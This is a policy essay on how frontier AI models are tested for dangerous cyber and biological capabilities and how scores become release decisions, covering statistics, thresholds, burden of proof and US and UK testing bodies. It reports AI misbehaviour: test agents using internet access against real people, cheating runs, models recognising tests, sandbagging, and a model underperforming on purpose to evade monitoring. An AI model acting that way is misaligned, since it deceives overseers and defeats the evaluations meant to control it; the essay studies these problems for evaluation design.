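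The obvious remedy is to cut off internet access, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers can look things up. The institute used to allow internet access for that reason, until some of its agents used that access to act against real people in a test it reported in August. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most of its work around October 1, with tighter controls and live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable, even on the same tasks.

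Models can also leave clues for one another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that took advantage of progress a different model had made on the same system. RAND was worried about companies that only partly repair their systems after an attack, but a tester who forgot to reset a range between models would also give the second model credit for the first one's work.

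NIST recommends that testers tell the model clearly what is forbidden and read the transcripts of each run with help from AI tools. Reading transcripts is slow, but without it testers cannot tell whether a score of 12% on 200 attempts reflects 24 successful attacks, or 20 successful attacks and four answers the model looked up.

### Agreement with other tests

Two suites meant to measure hacking ability should rank models in roughly the same order. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on both narrow tasks and a cyber range called The Last Ones. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

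This could mean that The Last Ones measures something the narrow tasks miss, such as the ability to keep a plan going for hours, which UK AISI built it largely to test, or that the range has quirks that suit some models better than others. More ranges would help to separate these explanations. UK AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them. It adds that the record of a stalled attack doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of its plan.

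Agreement between two estimates is weaker evidence when they share a method. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. For software tasks, METR's figures implied 4.2 months. The estimates are close, but both measure task length by how long human experts take, so an error in that method would affect both.

### From the test to the world

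Reviewers ultimately want to know whether a high score means more harm, but hardly anyone has tested this. The best attempt so far is a biology trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers preregistered the trial and ran it between June and August 2025.

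Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference far too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and when the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

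The models in the trial had done well on written biology benchmarks, so the result is a reason not to treat those scores as a measure of what a novice can do in a laboratory. It doesn't show that the models were harmless, because a trial in which only about nine of 153 people finish the sequence can miss a fairly large effect, and the participants may have been poor at getting help from a chatbot. The models are also out of date. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and a government with 30 days to review a new model could not run a similar trial.

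UK AISI can't attack real companies to check how well its hacking ranges predict real attacks, though it plans to follow the results of AI-assisted tests of real systems. In the meantime, it has made the ranges harder. Zero Energy has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for the attacker to find. But it has no security staff responding to the attack, no cloud services and no real users, according to Help Net Security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both statements are reasonable, so the significance of the result depends heavily on which companies a reviewer is worried about.

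Outside testers want the same improvement. RAND thinks evaluations probably need defenders who can detect an attack and fight back, though adding them would cost much more. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-assisted security testing, says in Axios's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that testers are still "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He said this in July, before Zero Energy, but his point still applies.

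### When a second team repeats the test

A second team should be able to run the same suite on the same model and get about the same score. It often can't, because the score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested in September on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day: 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory during a task.

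The foundation treats the 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing developers. The 99.9% would be more useful to a reviewer of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can choose whichever harness works best. If the limit were 80%, the model would score below it with one harness and above it with the other. A pass criterion therefore has to name the harness, or require the reviewer to try several and use the highest score.

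Scoring can make an even larger difference. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In June, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, and more testing would not have settled which one to use. METR didn't consider the figures robust, and says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

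Even with the same harness and scoring, two teams may be testing slightly different models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that companies sometimes serve the same model with a shorter memory or less numerical precision, which can weaken it. It tells evaluators to record the provider, the settings and the version of the test, and to keep complete logs. If a second team gets 5% where the first got 12%, it can use these records to find out why.

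### Models that recognise a test

All these checks depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell, or suspects, that it is being tested. Simulated companies with no real employees give it plenty of clues. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old. Given one transcript of each kind, it would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

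Evaluation awareness is a problem for a safety review if it changes how the model behaves. The model might follow rules more carefully, or it might deliberately do worse at tasks it could complete, which researchers call sandbagging. A model could learn to do this without anyone intending it, for example if training rewarded it for appearing harmless, or a dishonest developer could train a model to sandbag.

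A model's awareness of being tested has already prevented one outside evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release in February 2026 and saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often said it was probably being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

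Testers can count the transcripts in which a model says it suspects a test, but they can't easily identify those in which it suspects one without saying so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes measuring this unstated awareness as an open research question. A developer could also train a model to stop mentioning its suspicions, which would reduce the count to zero without otherwise changing how the model behaves.

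Researchers have had some success at recovering hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train models to underperform in certain conditions and another team try to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably, but training the suspect models on a single correct demonstration of a task restored their full performance. The same training sometimes improved normal models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform. This hardly matters to a government reviewer, because in either case the higher score is closer to what a determined attacker could get. The reviewer needs enough access to train the model, which an ordinary customer account doesn't provide.

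### What a low score shows

Once evaluators have ruled out cheating, a high score shows fairly clearly that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions. A low score is harder to interpret because it has many possible explanations, most of which have nothing to do with a lack of ability. For example, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt.

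| Possible explanation | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| The range was impossible to solve | Whether any person or other model has solved it |
| Safeguards made the model refuse | Whether they were switched off, and whether the logs contain refusals |
| It ran out of tokens or had poor tools | Whether it does better with a larger budget or another harness |
| The provider served a weakened version | Whether the model matches its known scores on other tests |
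| It underperformed on purpose | Whether a little training on similar tasks raises the score sharply |
| It lacked the ability | What remains after the other checks |

Some of these explanations are easy to rule out here. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12, so the range was solvable. UK AISI had also disabled the safeguards. The other explanations are harder to rule out, because UK AISI says that better tools, bigger budgets or a person steering the model could all improve results on the range. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

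A reviewer could conclude from the failures that GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone with that budget and those tools, is much worse at this kind of attack than its successors. That would help in judging whether the model could run such an attack by itself. Finding out whether a skilled criminal could use it to break into a similar company would require a different test, in which a person works with the model.

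## How scores become a pass or a fail

A reviewer who accepts a test score still has to decide whether the model passes. A model that completes a simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts might pass, fail or be approved with conditions. The outcome depends on what the threshold measures, how often the reviewer is willing to be wrong, and whether the developer has to show that the model is safe or the government has to show that it is dangerous.

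### What a threshold can measure

A government could set its threshold on any of the five things in this table. The figures are invented, except for the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which appears in the two American bills.

| Threshold on | A model crosses it if | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Training records |
| Capability | It takes over more than 10% of simulated networks | Results from a valid evaluation suite |
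| Added risk | It raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points | Estimates of that chance with and without the model |
| Total risk | The yearly chance of such an attack is above 2% once it is released | An estimate covering every way the attack could happen |
| Strength of safeguards | Expert testers find a universal jailbreak within 500 hours | Attacks on the safeguards that customers will face |

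The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using it only to select models for closer examination. Capability is a better guide, though the harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets are defended.

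A risk threshold takes those things into account by limiting the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. It is the most principled kind of threshold and the hardest to apply. Risk is difficult to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from, and because the necessary information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and weak targets.

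For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the risk a model adds to a baseline. The baseline is hard to choose. If it includes competitors' models, a developer can excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model. Five developers could also release models one after another, each staying within the limit by adding only 0.1 percentage points of risk, and together raise the total by half a point.

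Developers sometimes use their own earlier models as the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Clearing a weaker model this way takes little effort, but the result is only as reliable as the decision about the stronger model.

Safety rules in other industries are little help in choosing an acceptable level of risk because they vary so widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of such rules in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

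They recommend setting a limit on risk first and working back from it to a capability threshold. Suppose a government will tolerate one extra $1 billion cyberattack in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. Its analysts expect 20 criminal groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. They think that the safeguards will stop 99% of the groups, and that the model succeeds against real networks a twentieth as often as against simulated ones. If *s* is its success rate on the simulations, then

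20 × 0.01 × *s*/20 ≤ 0.001

so *s* can be at most 10%. If the safeguards stop only 90% of the groups, the limit falls to 1%.

The calculation gives a reason for the 10% limit, but all of its inputs are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues would therefore let risk estimates inform decisions, for now, but not determine them. Developers also have a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide the work, so that one assessor judges how likely a terrorist is to obtain a pathogen and another judges how likely the terrorist is to release it. Even a rough limit is useful if officials set it before testing, because a developer with a finished model can easily persuade itself that the risk is acceptable.

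### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

Developers' own thresholds mostly describe capabilities in words. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could create new ones.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

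On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the level.

The strongest evidence came from tests on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's security experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in 12 hours or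 less.

Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened", so OpenAI could have defended either verdict, and it chose the stricter one. That choice would have been harder if reaching the Critical level had barred OpenAI from releasing Astra.

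Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with new ones (CB-2). It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and later said the same of Claude Opus 5.5. It still applied protective measures for both levels to Mythos 5, according to the AI news site gentic.news.

Developers can also change the wording of a threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to describe a model that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now describes a model that could stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a moderately resourced team without being able to replace its specialist might have crossed the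 old threshold and not the new one.

### Why a model over the threshold can still be released

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, neither the High level nor the Critical level rules out a model's release. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was at the Critical level.

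This is reasonable because a capability does harm only if attackers can use it, and defenders may want it too. By default, Astra completes 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw is real by using it. It completes 92% for customers approved under the Daybreak Blue programme.

OpenAI went further in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws. It rated the model Critical and released it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. If the Critical level barred release, outside security researchers could not use the model for the same work.

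When crossing a threshold only triggers safeguards, the release decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's framework is vague about that. In 2023 OpenAI allowed release only if a model's risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or below. Since 2025 it has required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this phrase would fit any level of dangerous capability. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader criticism stated in its title. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

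A safeguards threshold could be numerical, but it would have to account for attackers who try more than once. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would get through at least once about 83% of the time. The 83% figure overstates the danger, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and runs classifiers behind the model's own refusals. Repeated attempts may also resemble one another, in which case they would not be independent. OpenAI also reports a more suitable measure, in which the model succeeds only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attacks.

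Some weaknesses are harder to express as a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and that, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught. OpenAI released it partly because in other tests it was more likely to stay within its instructions. A government reviewer with the same evidence might reasonably have asked for better monitoring before release.

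### Ten attempts

Even a precise capability threshold will misclassify some models, because the result of a small test depends partly on chance. Suppose reviewers want to stop models that would complete a simulated attack 40% of the time and clear models that would complete it 10% of the time. They give each model ten attempts and fail it if three or more succeed.

A model with a true rate of 40% passes if it completes the attack no more than twice. Treating the attempts as independent, the chances of zero, one and two completions add up to

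0.6¹⁰ + 10(0.4)(0.6⁹) + 45(0.4²)(0.6⁸) ≈ 0.006 + 0.040 + 0.121 ≈ 17%

so about one dangerous model in six gets a false pass. The same calculation for a model with a true rate of 10% gives a 7% chance of a false fail.

| Rule | 40% model passes | 10% model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, fail at 3 or more | 17% | 7% |
| 10 attempts, fail at 4 or more | 38% | 1% |
| 50 attempts, fail at 12 or more | Under 1% | Under 1% |

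Raising the cut from three to four fails fewer harmless models but passes more dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose developers submit 20 models, two of them dangerous. With the higher cut, reviewers can expect about one fewer false fail and 0.4 more false passes. The higher cut is therefore better only if a false pass is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false fail. Reviewers who think a false pass is much worse than the few months' delay caused by a false fail should keep the cut at three.

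Running more attempts reduces both errors, but no number of attempts helps much with a model close to the limit. If three or more successes in ten attempts count as a fail, a model with a true success rate of 25% passes about 53% of the time.

Small tests are also unreliable for comparing models. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. The later version looks twice as capable, and with a cutoff of four completions, it would fail while the earlier one would pass.

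Fisher's exact test checks whether chance could explain the gap. If the nine successes were divided at random between two groups of ten attempts, a split at least as unlikely as the one observed would occur about 37% of the time (two-sided *p* ≈ 0.37), so the two scores don't reliably show a difference. With the same success rates over 40 attempts each, *p* would be about 0.01. The later version did solve a range that the earlier one had failed to solve, which is separate evidence that it had improved.

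### How many clean runs show that a rate is low

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence for a developer's claim that its model almost never completes an attack. A model that succeeds 25% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 26%.

To claim a rate below 1%, the developer needs enough clean runs, meaning runs without a single completion, that a model with a rate of 1% would be unlikely to produce them all. It therefore needs the smallest *n* for which

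0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which is 299. The number rises quickly as the claimed rate falls.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Rate below 10% | 29 |
| Rate below 5% | 59 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the model completed the attack once, the developer would need more runs, about 473 in total, to claim a rate below 1%. The developer should also decide on the number of runs in advance, since otherwise it could keep testing until the results looked good.

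The runs also have to be independent, and in practice they rarely are. If a developer runs its model 299 times against one network, it learns a lot about that network and little about others. The model may fail every time because it lacks one trick that this network requires. Ten runs on each of thirty networks would be better, but still not as good as 300 unrelated runs, because each network's quirks affect all ten of its runs.

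Such a test takes a lot of compute when the attack is long. At UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 299 runs could use nearly 30 billion tokens. When the threshold is low and the attack is long, a reviewer might do better to test the individual steps, which take fewer tokens to repeat, and argue from those results.

### Who has to prove it

Suppose the limit is a true success rate of 10% and a model completes 2 of 10 attempts. This result shows with 95% confidence that the model's true rate is above 3.7%, and with the same confidence that it is below 51%. The limit lies between these bounds, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

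If a model must be *shown dangerous*, the government has to prove that its rate is above 10%. It can't, so the developer may release the model. If the model must be *shown safe*, the developer has to prove that the rate is below 10%. The developer can't, so it may not release the model. Under a *cannot rule out* rule, precautions apply whenever the evidence doesn't rule out a dangerous rate, as is the case here.

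Statistically, "cannot rule out" is as demanding as "shown safe", because the developer avoids the precautions only by proving that the rate is low. The two standards differ in what happens when the developer can't prove it. In August, OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra and carried on with the rest. Anthropic had done something similar in 2025, when it applied a stricter level of protection to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model required it.

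The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer wants. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from a short test with few attempts, because the government will struggle to prove anything with it. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it has a reason to pay for hundreds of runs. This is an argument for putting the burden on the developer, which also has the model, the computers and usually more money, though someone else should still choose the test.

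Showing that a model is safe becomes harder as models improve. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, describes Anthropic's attempt to rule out that the model had reached a threshold for autonomous work. With one experimental setup, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task where the threshold was 100-fold. According to the post, Anthropic's conclusion then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. A strict "shown safe" rule might have blocked the release, while a "shown dangerous" rule would have allowed it almost regardless of the survey results.

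gentic.news argues that a single threshold at the top of the scale biases developers towards deciding that a model hasn't crossed it. It suggests adding warning levels lower down. A model that reached a warning level would get stronger safeguards and closer testing, and nobody would first have to prove that it could help make a new weapon.

### Margins and several tests

Reviewers can allow for what their tests miss by setting the failing threshold below the real limit. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model could do. If the limit is a 10% success rate and reviewers think better tools could double a model's success rate within a year, they should set the threshold at 5%. A model that never succeeds in testing then needs 59 runs to pass instead of 29, and a larger number of harmless models will fail.

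Most reviews use several tests, and the rule for combining their results can matter as much as the threshold for each test. Suppose a reviewer runs five independent versions of the ten-attempt test, each with a threshold of three.

| The model fails the review if it fails | 40% model passes | 10% model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five tests | Under 1% | 30% |
| At least three of the five | 4% | Under 1% |
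| All five | 60% | Almost never |

The majority rule looks best here, but only because all five tests measure the same ability. If one test covers hacking and another covers pathogens, a dangerous result on either should be enough to fail the model, since being bad at working with pathogens doesn't make it safer at hacking. The reviewer then has to make each test more accurate to keep false fails down.

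OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to decide whether Astra could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It based the thresholds for three tests on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, and the threshold for the tacit knowledge test on the experts' consensus answers.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
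| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended questions on published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as successes, and two when they were counted as failures. Counting them as successes is more cautious, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI calls the thresholds "indicative" and treated Astra as High as a precaution, adding that laboratory studies might lead it to revise that decision. It also thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

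For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI ran four other tests, including predictions of which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of different mammals. Astra scored below all four thresholds. OpenAI says setting thresholds for three of these tests was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A score far below a threshold is reassuring even if the experts were somewhat wrong. On the coronavirus test, the better of the two versions scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. On a test of packaging viral vectors, which are used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 against 0.600, which leaves much less room for error in the threshold.

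### Conditions, expiry and retesting

A reviewer can avoid some of the worst errors by using two limits instead of one. Koessler and colleagues describe the use of this approach in industries such as nuclear power and shipping. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. If the risk falls between the limits, an operator may go ahead once it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, which usually means until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

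For an AI model, the middle result would be a conditional pass. Suppose reviewers give a model ten attempts at a task. They clear it for public release if it succeeds at most once, and refuse release if it succeeds five or more times. If it succeeds two to four times, the developer may release it only to vetted customers.

| | Public release | Vetted customers only | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
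| 40% model | 5% | 59% | 37% |
| 10% model | 74% | 26% | Under 1% |

The dangerous model now reaches the public about 5% of the time, compared with 17% under the single cut at three, but about a quarter of harmless models face restrictions they don't need. Reviewers could lift those restrictions fairly quickly after a second round of tests.

The conditions attached to a pass need their own tests. If a model passes because only approved hospitals will have it, the reviewer should check how easily a criminal could pose as a hospital. If it passes because a classifier blocks attacks, the reviewer should specify the classifier's version in the pass. Otherwise the developer could weaken the classifier after customers complain and still claim to have passed.

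A pass should also have an expiry date, because a model can become more dangerous even if its weights don't change. Someone may build a better harness for it, or computing may become cheap enough for attackers to make 1,000 attempts instead of ten. The rule has to specify what happens on the expiry date. If the model can stay available until officials act, a slow agency effectively extends every pass, but if it must go offline, the delay can hurt a developer that applied for renewal months earlier. A reasonable compromise is to extend the pass automatically for a limited time if the developer has submitted its new evidence by the deadline.

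An expiry date is no use for a model that anyone can download, so the reviewer has to set a much larger margin at the start to allow for several years of better tools.

A new version of the model or a serious jailbreak should prompt a new test before the expiry date. A new product may also call for one, even if the model stays the same. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day has more chances to do something harmful than a chatbot that only answers questions, so a reviewer might want to test it separately.

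New information about the tests can also cast doubt on an earlier pass. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed one of its assessments partly to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cyber evaluations. A faulty answer key or a leaked test would be a similar reason to review a pass.

To avoid delaying small updates, a reviewer could rerun part of the suite after each one and order a full retest only if the score had changed. Ten attempts on each version would be too few to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one. With forty, the reviewer would detect a change of that size most of the time.

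## Who decides, and what reasons they owe

Suppose one official sets the failing score, has a model attempt a task ten times, and announces the verdict. If three successes mean the model fails the review, and a model he likes succeeds three times, he may decide that one of the successes was doubtful. He could do this without being dishonest, because most people look harder for faults in results they dislike.

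A review involves setting the standard, running the tests, deciding whether the model passes, and hearing the developer's challenge to that decision. Existing and proposed systems divide these jobs differently.

| | Sets the standard | Runs the tests | Decides | Hears a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Congress and the FDA | The company | The FDA | Senior FDA officials, then a court |
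| FRONTIER Act | Congress, the Commerce Department and verifiers | A private verifier | The commerce secretary, in emergencies only | The secretary, then a court |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director | Treasury, NSA and CISA share the benchmarking process | The NSA director, on one reading | Nobody |
| Fable 5 suspension | Nobody | Amazon's researchers, later CAISI | The commerce secretary | Nobody outside the department, in practice |

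Drug companies run their own trials, but the FDA discusses the design beforehand and reanalyses the data afterwards. The last column matters more. In June, Anthropic negotiated with the administration that had restricted its models.

### The NSA director's two jobs

The executive order doesn't make clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model is above it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the director does both, and objects that nobody outside the process can catch the director's errors.

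The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it also has its own use for a model that is unusually good at hacking. Under the White House order, developers can offer the government up to 30 days of early access to a "covered frontier model". An agency that wanted an early look at more models would have a reason to set the threshold for coverage low. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has done this, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

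### Federally funded centers as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers. Universities, nonprofits and companies run these centers under long-term agreements with federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies. The federation names four as examples, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

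The proposal borrows its procedure from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. In FedRAMP, an outside assessor tests a service's security, and a government agency then decides whether to authorise it. Agencies would likewise keep the final decision about a model. A cloud company normally hires and pays its own FedRAMP assessor, whereas the research centers would not depend on developers' money, because their agreements restrict outside work. The proposal is better than FedRAMP on this point.

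The Federation of American Scientists concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money. It calls both manageable, since the centers already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That is plausible for the money, but the review lasts at most 30 days. An assessor who spent ten of them repeating the tests would leave the NSA with 20. It might be better for the assessor to watch the tests as they happen and check the logs.

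The centers are also more independent of developers than of the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, each must have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsor, meant to help it give objective advice. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon and itself sponsors one of the four suggested centers, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Such a center would probably tell the NSA that its scoring software was broken, but might hesitate to say that the agency's director had treated a company unfairly. Laboratories sponsored by the Energy Department, several of which do classified work, would have less to lose by saying so.

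There is also a case for leaving the NSA director to both set the standard and apply it. The staff who set a 10% limit know what it was meant to prevent, and might recognise that a model scoring 8% has the one skill a hostile group lacks, while an outsider applying the number would pass that model. Fewer people would see the secrets, and the decision would come sooner. A director who does both jobs also can't blame a bad decision on somebody else's standard, which reduces Bovens's problem of many hands.

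American law allows a single agency to write rules, investigate breaches and decide cases, and many agencies do all three. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that investigating and judging the same case does not by itself deny a fair hearing. These are decent reasons to let one official set the threshold and apply it, as long as the official fixes it before testing and someone else checks the work, but they don't justify letting the same official hear appeals.

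### How independent the testers are

Critics have worried more about the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, than about the NSA, mainly because CAISI's troubles have been public. In April 2026 the White House asked the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times) reports that some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

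The center stopped publishing its assessments in June because officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times report. It continued testing models internally. The halt was meant to last while the administration implemented the executive order. The framework was ready by August 1, but the center still wasn't publishing in November. White House officials also told the center to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the same report.

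Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported. Some people think this could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. But an informal arrangement leaves few records, so if an aide asked by telephone for a softer conclusion, a later investigator might find no trace of the request.

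The center's $10 million budget is also a problem, because a small tester depends on developers for access, explanations and sometimes equipment. Anthropic, for example, has promised computing power for government testing. This dependence gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though it needn't make them lenient. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it pays, but not a government department.

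UK AISI isn't fully independent either. It is part of a government department, so ministers could tell it to stop publishing. It also relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. But it has more money, and it publishes often enough that people would notice if it stopped.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that may decide how much of this arrangement survives. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

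*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period. Its report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. Under the reported charter, the Force is to cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation, among other things. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

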